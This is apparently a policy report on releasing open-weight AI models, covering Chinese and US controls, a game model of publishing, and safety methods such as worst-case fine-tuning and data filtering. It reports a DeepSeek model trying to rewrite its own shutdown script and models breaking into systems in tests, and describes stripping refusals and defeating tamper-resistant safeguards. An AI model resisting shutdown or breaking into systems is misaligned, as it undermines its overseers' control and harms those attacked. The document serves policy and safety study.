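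The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but its registration requirement took effect immediately. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), companies must register before they export any listed technology and must state its recipient, destination country and intended use. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The weights of GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model at hacking, were public by the same date, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro while the registration requirement was in force, so officials had a clear opportunity to object.

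So far, the new system has not visibly stopped a release. But it makes a change of policy easier to carry out, because the government gets advance notice of releases and has a procedure it could use to refuse them.

### Restraint by the laboratories themselves

Some Chinese laboratories have become more cautious without being ordered to. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 12-page risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December. The company still commits to open weights, but a model approved for its online service will now need separate approval before anyone can download it. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports restrictions on releasing the weights of the most capable models.

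Test results published about a week earlier show why the two approvals should differ. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the guardrails, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for open release.

DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest open model available at the time and with the leading closed ones. Under this marginal-risk method, DeepSeek's restraint depends on what other laboratories release. If Moonshot or an American laboratory publishes a stronger model first, DeepSeek's next one will add less to what people can already download and should pass more easily. Each release can therefore loosen the limit on the next, even if every laboratory follows its own policy honestly.

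MiniMax has gone further with its new model, M4. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that the company found M4 could break published encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, find serious unknown flaws in widely used code, and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China. Ma writes for Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible, and nobody outside the company has shown how well the restrictions survive further training. Still, the claim that Chinese laboratories will publish everything they make is out of date.

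### The race as a choice between two countries

The race argument can be modeled as a simple game in which two countries have equally strong models and must each decide whether to publish the weights. A country that publishes alone gains 5 points of benefit because it gets all the adoption. If both publish, they share the adoption and gain 2 points each. A country that withholds while the other publishes loses 2 points as developers leave. Misuse harms both countries once either publishes, and a second publication adds no further harm because a criminal needs only one good model.

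The numbers are invented, but they show how the answer changes with the size of the harm. The table gives one country's result, and the other country's is the mirror image:

| What happens | Harm of 1 | Harm of 4 | Harm of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This country publishes alone | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Only the other country publishes | −3 | −6 | −10 |
| Both publish | 1 | −2 | −6 |

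When the harm is 1, each country does better by publishing, whether or not the other does (4 rather than 0 if the other doesn't publish, and 1 rather than −3 if it does). Both gain when both publish, so neither has reason to want an agreement. This probably describes most open models in use today.

When the harm is 4, each country still does better by publishing, regardless of what the other does (1 rather than 0 if the other withholds, and −2 rather than −6 if the other publishes). But if both publish, each gets −2, whereas each would get 0 if both withheld. An agreement to withhold would benefit both, but each would be tempted to break it.

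When the harm is 8, a country that publishes alone gets −3, compared with 0 if both withhold. A country therefore publishes only if it expects the other to, and both could easily withhold if they trusted each other. With these numbers, a country should withhold if it is more than 57% confident that the other will too. Good information about the other side's intentions could be enough to get both to withhold, without any threat.

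More generally, an agreement is worthwhile if the harm exceeds the 2 points each country gains when both publish. If the harm also exceeds the 5 points a country gains by publishing alone, the agreement holds without a penalty.

The race argument is right about the part of the table where the other country has already published. Publishing is then better by 4 points at every level of harm, because the harm has already happened. But this holds only if the two countries' models are equally strong. The best American closed models have been four to seven months ahead at hacking, so an American laboratory that withholds one keeps its extra abilities out of circulation until a Chinese laboratory catches up.

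The two countries' benefits also differ, because an American open model takes customers from American closed ones. Suppose being the only one to publish were worth just 3 points to the United States. If the harm were 4, the United States would lose a point by publishing first, so it would withhold as long as China did. China would still be tempted to publish, because its benefit would still be 5. In practice, American laboratories already keep their strongest models closed, so the outcome depends mostly on how much harm Chinese officials think a release would do to China.

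### Why checking matters

An agreement not to publish model weights would be easier to check than most arms agreements in one respect, because people would notice within hours if weights appeared on Hugging Face.

That speed is useful because the countries would face the same choice with every generation of models. In the middle column, a country that breaks the agreement gains 1 point now. If the other country responds by publishing its own later models, both get −2 instead of 0 each time. Let *w* be the weight a country gives each generation compared with the one before. Its later losses add up to

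2(*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …) = 2*w* / (1 − *w*),

which exceeds the 1-point gain whenever *w* is more than a third. A government that cares even moderately about the future would therefore keep the agreement, provided that it expected the other side to catch it.

This could fail in three ways. Retaliation can't recall a model that has already been published, so the first breach would do its full damage. A government could also claim that a model had leaked, and the other side might be unable to tell whether that was true. The claim would be plausible, because Meta's first LLaMA model reached the public through a leak. Finally, unless the two countries agreed on which models are too dangerous to publish, each would call its own releases harmless.

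Shared tests would help with that last difficulty. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights, so foreign testers can examine a Chinese model in time to influence the decision. China and the United States would also need the power to make their own laboratories comply with a deal. Webster says Beijing has this power. Washington might find it harder, because the executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A deal between the two countries would also not bind Mistral in France or any other developer that caught up.

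### What Trump and Xi settled

The two governments now have a forum to discuss such a deal. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In October, China's commerce ministry asked Washington to make good use of the dialogue, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports.

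Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In its account of the talks, China referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

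Neither government has announced a shared limit on publishing weights, a common definition of a dangerous model or a way to check compliance. The incident channel could still be useful for open models, because each government would have somebody to call if a published model turned out to have a dangerous ability its makers had missed.

### American measures against Chinese models

Without an agreement, the United States can try to restrict Chinese models by itself. It has adopted some of the possible measures and held back on others:

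| Measure | Status | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, which limits exports to named companies | Z.ai listed in January 2025; DeepSeek approved for listing but still unlisted in June 2026 | American suppliers |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Alibaba added in June 2026 | Mainly the Pentagon and its contractors |
| Removal from civilian agencies | In force for DeepSeek | Agencies and their software suppliers |
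| Official warnings and public pressure on companies | Under consideration in summer 2026 | Nobody is obliged to |
| Limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres | New rule in November 2026 | Data-centre operators |
| Ban on private use | Not adopted | American companies and hosts |

American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A researcher quoted in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) pointed out that by June the department had made no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. China's foreign ministry opposed the list as an abuse of national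 security, and experts cited in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) called the delay a positive signal for relations.

The think tank American Action Forum writes in *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* that listing a laboratory would effectively cut off American access to its technology without a licence. This seems too strong for open weights, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a published model sends the company nothing. Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, when Z.ai had been on the list for 18 months.

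A listing can make it harder for a laboratory to buy American chips and software for its next model. It may also lead cautious legal departments to reject models their companies could lawfully use. American developers of open models would gain some of those customers, but American suppliers would lose the laboratory's business.

**Limits on government use.** In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order was originally dated 24 July, the day of the industry's open letter. The order covers products that other companies have developed using DeepSeek's technology, exempts national security systems and lets agencies ask for exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products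 from federal civilian agencies* (2026) makes clear that it does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek.

A government can enforce this kind of rule even after a lab has published the weights, because it controls its own purchases. Agencies and their suppliers have to find out what is inside the software, and Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls products built on DeepSeek a major tracking challenge. The order names only DeepSeek, so it does not itself prevent an agency from switching to Kimi or Qwen.

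*US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, which makes Qwen, to its list in June. Similarly, this listing mainly affects military contracts and does not forbid private companies from running Qwen.

Both measures could help American open developers a little by reserving a large customer for American suppliers, although an agency that removes DeepSeek may well buy a closed model instead. They also strain relations with China, whose commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" in response. The ministry also objected to sanctions that the State Department had imposed the day before on five Chinese companies, but according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), those concerned trade secrets stolen from Google, not open models.

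**Public warnings.** American Action Forum reports that the administration was considering official advisories about Chinese laboratories and pressure on the American companies that use their models. A warning cannot stop anyone from using a model, but it may influence large companies that worry about their reputation, which are the customers American open developers most want. A warning does little harm if it names a weakness that testers have found, because companies can then fix the weakness or choose another model. A general warning against all Chinese models would be less useful, given CAISI's mixed results.

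**Controls on chips and computing** take effect before a model exists, so it doesn't matter that nobody can recall published weights. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that a rule the Commerce Department introduced in November, together with OpenAI and Anthropic's new blocks on distillation, has put Chinese developers under severe pressure. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule restricts their access to data centres outside China, and that the pressure is delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

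Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose that each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier at release, and that the frontier moves steadily. Moonshot's newest model would then be eight months behind on average with a release every six months, and eleven months behind with a release every twelve. Defenders would get about three more months, and probably somewhat longer, since a laboratory with less computing power may also produce weaker models. The gain would be smaller if other Chinese laboratories released comparable models between Moonshot's releases.

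This measure reduces the risk from future Chinese releases more than the others do. It also gives American open developers time to catch up, though it doesn't fund their models. It will hurt American companies that rely on cheap Chinese models, since they will get fewer new ones. The controls might even encourage openness in China, where a shortage of chips already gives start-ups a reason to let other companies run their models.

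The United States could also restrict exports of its own laboratories' model weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

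An open developer would be worse off under the same rule. It could never know who had downloaded its weights, so it could not publish them without a licence covering the whole world. The rule would not affect Kimi or GLM. Of all the American measures, export controls on weights would harm American open developers the most and their Chinese competitors the least.

### Could a ban on published weights work?

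Some American officials and companies have wanted to keep Chinese open models out of the country altogether. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) examine what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one.

The US government could enforce part of a ban on Chinese models by ordering Hugging Face to remove the files and forbidding American cloud companies from selling access to the models. Most large businesses would obey. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 secretly would be difficult, because few places in the country have the hardware and the companies that rent it out keep records.

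Stopping copies would be much harder. Kimi K3's weights fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Foreign websites would still offer the files, and smaller models run on laptops, where inspectors would not see them. Hosts would also have to decide what to do about derivatives, which can be hard to trace.

The ban would therefore work best against people who obey the law, as Amodei argued in July. A criminal group could keep its copy of a model or rent machines in another country. The ban would do more to reduce the risks of hidden faults and dependence on China, because the businesses facing those risks are mostly ones that would comply.

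A ban would also shift a good deal of spending. American customers who lost Kimi or Qwen would need a replacement, and the House committees found no American open model that competes on both price and performance. Many customers would have to go back to closed models at several times the price. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit first, although Anthropic says it does not want a ban. American developers of open models would benefit only as fast as they could produce comparable models, and those who build on Chinese weights would have to start again.

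## Measures meant to serve both safety and leadership

Laboratories, researchers and think tanks have proposed measures, instead of bans, that they hope would make open models safer and help a country publish better ones. To do both, a measure has to reduce the harm people can do with published weights without making the model much worse, costlier or slower to release.

### Testing the worst version of a model

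A developer learns little about criminal use by testing only the version it plans to publish, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker before the company published gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with over a million dollars' worth of computing time, able to train a finished model further but not to build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

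The researchers first rewarded the model for going along with harmful requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it stayed about as capable. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It roughly matched o3 on four outside tests and was generally a little better than other open models of the time. The hacking version barely improved, and every model failed completely on the simulated networks unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general skills, such as time management and tool use, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

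OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss stayed below the threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, has since reported one for its open model Inkling. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, trials by four outside organisations, and a version trained to comply with harmful requests. That version gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models.

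This kind of testing is fairly easy to reconcile with leadership, since it delayed gpt-oss only briefly. The cost would be a bigger burden for a university or a small company, which may not have a million dollars to spend on attacking its own model.

The results show only how much harm the testers managed to get out of the model, and a better attacker might get more. Wallace and colleagues had little training data for the most advanced skills, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can alter a model in ways other than further training, such as merging it with another model or deleting parts of it. No existing set of tests covers all the possibilities. Small changes in an attack's settings can also determine whether it works.

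Both laboratories relied on comparisons with other open models, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge can hide a gradual build-up of danger. Testing also does not make a model safer, so a developer whose model fails still has to reduce the danger or keep the weights private.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

One way to reduce the danger is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. In one version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

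The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filters. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on one type of question about biology relevant to weapons. The team then attacked the filtered models with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

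These results suggest that filtering serves both safety and leadership. It takes few resources, and a model's limited knowledge of virology won't matter to a company that wants it to answer customers' emails.

The protection is still modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two accelerator chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding the right text would be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. That expense would stop a casual attacker but not a government.

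An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. Someone who already has the right documents may gain less from a model, but it could still help them understand and apply the information.

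How thoroughly a developer filters also matters. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a similar closed model without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving the material is much weaker than removing it, so this finding does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it shows that a developer can truthfully claim to have filtered its data even if the filtering achieved very little.

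Stricter filters remove more harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a partial remedy, removing only the offending words and keeping the rest of the document. Casper and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Training text comes in hundreds of languages, and larger models may learn a subject from fewer examples and so need stricter filters. Developers also may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long, expensive training run.

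Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3's open version left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have restored some of Evo 2's missing ability by training it on the excluded genomes. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell how much protection remains.

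### Research that needs the weights

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so others could check the result. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reported in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that much of the measured resistance might have come from how some of the models' internal numbers happened to be scaled. Rescaling such numbers can make a model learn faster or slower while its answers stay exactly the same.

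After 293 steps of training on biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%, as one would expect if filtering helps. After rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model look resistant. It then needed 225 steps to answer 60% correctly, compared with 150 for the original filtered model.

This shows that the number of training steps is an unreliable measure of how well a safeguard resists attack. A developer who published a dangerous model because it had withstood 10,000 steps could be badly mistaken about its safety. The result does not show that the filtered model already contained the biology knowledge. The attack was much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and on questions left out of the training, the rescaled filtered model still scored somewhat lower than the unfiltered one (54% against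 60%, with only three runs of each).

Researchers could not have found this just by chatting with a model. Thinking Machines makes the same point about refusals, saying researchers know they are shallow only because they could examine open weights directly. Advocates of openness are right that this work makes AI safer, and the work corrected an optimistic result within about fourteen months.

However, the models in this example were small and deliberately unimpressive, so it does not support publishing the most capable ones. A laboratory can also give selected researchers access to its weights, but it may leave out its harshest critics. *Position* (2025), a paper addressed to regulators, proposes requiring frontier laboratories to publish small "analog" versions of their models, and argues that this would benefit both safety and innovation. Outsiders could study these versions at little risk,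 but a safeguard that works in a small model may behave differently in a larger one.

### Safeguards that resist alteration

Developers have also tried to build safeguards that are hard to remove with further training. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report their methods withstand thousands of training examples, but independent testers usually break them within several hundred steps. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

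A newer approach starts earlier. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical texts out of the training data and then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

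| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio rises with model size, which is encouraging because most safeguards have not become stronger as models grow. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training data, and an attacker could process that much text very cheaply. The leading open models are also hundreds of times larger than any model in the table, so nobody can be sure the trend holds at their size.

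Suppression made the largest model slightly worse at general questions and at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The model's advantage on medical questions over a model with word-by-word filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that suited the attacker best, but they did not try the kind of rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used, so their figures may also overstate the resistance.

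These safeguards are worth having if they require few resources. They delay unskilled attackers and protect companies that might otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it. They are not yet strong enough to justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without them.

### Choosing when to release, and to whom

If the safeguards might fail, the developer can still control the timing. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a detailed procedure for this, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It has six steps:

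1. Identify how open release would change the risks of misuse and accident.
2. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk, at a lower level of capability than for a closed model.
3. Analyse the risk before training, before release and afterwards, including what an attacker could do by altering the model.
4. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Reduce the risk, mostly before release, because few controls work later.
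6. Assign responsibility within the company and among the hosts and developers who use the model.

The zone determines what happens to the weights:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even after others modify the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with precautions | Release in stages, or only to approved users, while evaluation continues |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend release and re-evaluate |

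Concordia AI and Z.ai want the heaviest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light checks for those well behind. Most open developers would therefore notice little difference. The thresholds also depend on how well society can cope with an attack, so a model that is too dangerous this year might be acceptable once defences improve.

The weakness is in the second step, which calls for an overall judgement instead of a fixed score. Two honest developers could easily place the same model in different zones, and a developer that wants the publicity of a major release has an obvious reason to choose the green one. *Beyond the Binary*, which also proposes tying openness to demonstrated safety, points out that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous. A threshold that only some laboratories respect slows those laboratories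 and may do little for anyone else.

Z.ai itself staged the release of GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last, within ten weeks of its 14 August release statement. The industry takes an average of 63 days to fix a known software flaw, so this was barely enough time to fix what the partners found in the first week. Staging gave defenders some notice but did not make the published model less capable.

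If a model loses half its appeal every twelve weeks, holding back the weights for ten weeks reduces their total use by about 44%. The developer can offset much of that loss by selling access in the meantime without competition from other hosts. Staging may even increase revenue, which helps explain why commercial laboratories are willing to do it. Customers who need to run the model on their own machines lose the most.

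Thinking Machines would add a stage in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the developer could watch for misuse and cut off users' access. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, and says it captures most of the benefits of openness. Customers can adapt a model this way, but they don't get privacy or independence from the supplier. The company also admits that it has not decided what evidence should justify moving a model from one stage to the next.

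Engineers have also looked for technical compromises between open and closed release. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can reconstruct small hidden parts, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and let people run it without decrypting it, but existing systems can do this only for models with tens of millions of weights, which is thousands of times too small.

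Governments could require review of open models, which the American framework currently exempts. An August essay in Tech Policy Press cites Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and the essay argues that public weights are no reason to test the new model less rigorously. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* replies that the recent break-ins involved closed models and do not justify making every open model wait for federal review. A review limited to models near the frontier could address both points, since it would cover Muse Spark and leave nearly all other open developers alone.

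### Paying for safer open models

Governments can also offer developers incentives to take care. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting frontier laboratories cooperate with each other on safety, model theft and distillation without fear of a case under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. To qualify, a laboratory would have to promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

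Laboratories seem to want this protection. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have for years described antitrust worries as a barrier to working together on security. The problem grew worse in late 2024, when the American government withdrew its long-standing guidance on cooperation between competitors. The bargain would also give developers who build on open models a date for the next American release, which they don't have now.

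The measure could fail in several ways. A laboratory may decide that the protection is worth less than the sales it would lose to its own open model. The law would also need a rule for laboratories whose models keep failing the evaluation. Letting them keep the protection would leave them little reason to make their models safe enough to publish, but withdrawing it would give them a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The protection also covers only antitrust, so it would not help a developer sued by victims of a misused model.

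The R Street Institute's *Open-Source AI in America* responds to that second fear by proposing liability shields that vary with the risk, especially for less risky open projects. These would help small developers with little loss of safety. They would work less well for the most capable models, where a generous shield would remove part of the developer's reason to be careful.

The signatories of the July letter asked for subsidised computing and shared evaluation tools. Evaluation tools are the safer investment, because they make testing cheaper for small developers and are useful whether or not a model is published. Subsidised computing lowers the main barrier to American open models, but it supports work on capability as well as safety unless the government attaches conditions.

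Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, chiefly by promising to pay laboratories whose models meet standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and would take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. At $360 million each, $20 billion would cover the final training runs of about 55 models if it were spent on nothing else, but much of it would go to salaries, failed experiments and data. He also wants some government agencies to prefer secure American open models, and he wants closed laboratories to sell open laboratories the right to train on their models' outputs.

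Hedlin argues that the United States has the researchers and computing power to invent better safeguards and could share them with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing them could reduce risk even if Chinese models stayed more popular. He adds that the two countries would find it easier to agree on limits if both had frontier open models to give up. But the United States would first have to build such models, and publishing them would create some of the risk the agreement was meant to prevent.

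The plan depends on safeguards that do not exist yet. A prize can encourage people to invent them, provided the government is willing to pay nobody if every entry falls short. Officials might find it hard to withhold the money after announcing tens of billions of dollars to beat China.

### Whether users would choose the safer model

Hedlin's plan also assumes that people would use the safer models. Evidence so far suggests that most users give little thought to safeguards. The Manhattan Institute says developers choose Chinese models largely on price, even though independent tests found DeepSeek's models far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their restrictions.

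Careful testing does not seem to put users off. OpenAI's gpt-oss went through unusually thorough tests and was still widely downloaded. Users will probably accept a safer model if it is as good and as cheap. They are less likely to accept one that refuses legitimate work, a problem many defenders have had with closed models.

Some kinds of safety benefit the buyer. A company that lets an AI agent read its email wants one that resists hijacking, and might pay more for it. Few companies would pay extra for a model with less knowledge of biological viruses, because the benefit goes to everyone else, which is the usual reason for a subsidy.

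A popular, safer American model would help American leadership and reduce accidents and casual misuse, but the people who switch to it will mostly be ordinary companies. Someone planning an attack will look for the least restricted model available. The safer model would therefore reduce the most serious misuse, deliberate attacks by skilled people, only if its safeguards also spread to the rival models those people would otherwise use.

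### When the danger cannot be separated from the use

Biology is a promising area for making open models safer. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings in specific documents, so a developer could leave those documents out of the training data and still have a model that reasons well. The company says whether this would work is an open question, since a capable model might work out the missing facts.

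Hacking ability is harder to filter out, because a model that repairs a flaw in a program has to find the flaw and understand how an attacker could use it. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities that filtering may be unable to separate. The gpt-oss tests suggest that the problem goes beyond security knowledge. If that model failed at hacking mainly because it managed its time and tools badly, fixing those faults to improve its programming would also improve its hacking.

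Suppose an American laboratory trains the best open model for writing and repairing software, and finds that it is also the best open model for breaking into networks. Worst-case testing would confirm the danger but not reduce it. Filtering everything about security from the training data would make the model worse at writing secure code and leave its general skill intact. A tamper-resistant safeguard would have to allow repairs and block attacks, although both involve much of the same work and differ in who owns the computer. Releasing the model in stages would give defenders time, but the same model would eventually be released.

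Safety and leadership now require different decisions. Someone who puts severe risk first would keep the new model's weights private, give vetted defenders access through a hosted service, and publish the weights only when defenders had repaired the worst flaws or an equally capable open model had appeared elsewhere. Until then, businesses that want open weights would keep building on Chinese models, and small organisations outside the vetted group would go without the new model.

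Someone who puts open-model leadership first would publish after a short head start for defenders. They could cite the argument, made in the letter that Microsoft hosts, that defenders need strong models too. They could also point out that if the United States withheld the model for longer, a Chinese laboratory might publish something similar within months, and the United States would have lost the customers and gained only a delay. But publication would give every attacker immediate access to the model, including those who would never have found a substitute.

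The government could require a licence to release model weights, but the courts might object on free-speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do. Such protections could require the government to justify each refusal. This would be easier for a model with proven hacking ability than for one that officials merely distrust.

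The tests behind gpt-oss and Inkling don't resolve the conflict between safety and leadership, because both companies justified release largely by showing that their models added little to what people could already download. A laboratory that follows this rule can still win users with lower prices, better support or a more generous licence. But if programming and hacking skills rise together, it can't be the first to publish a much better open programming model, because that model would also be much better at hacking and would fail the test.
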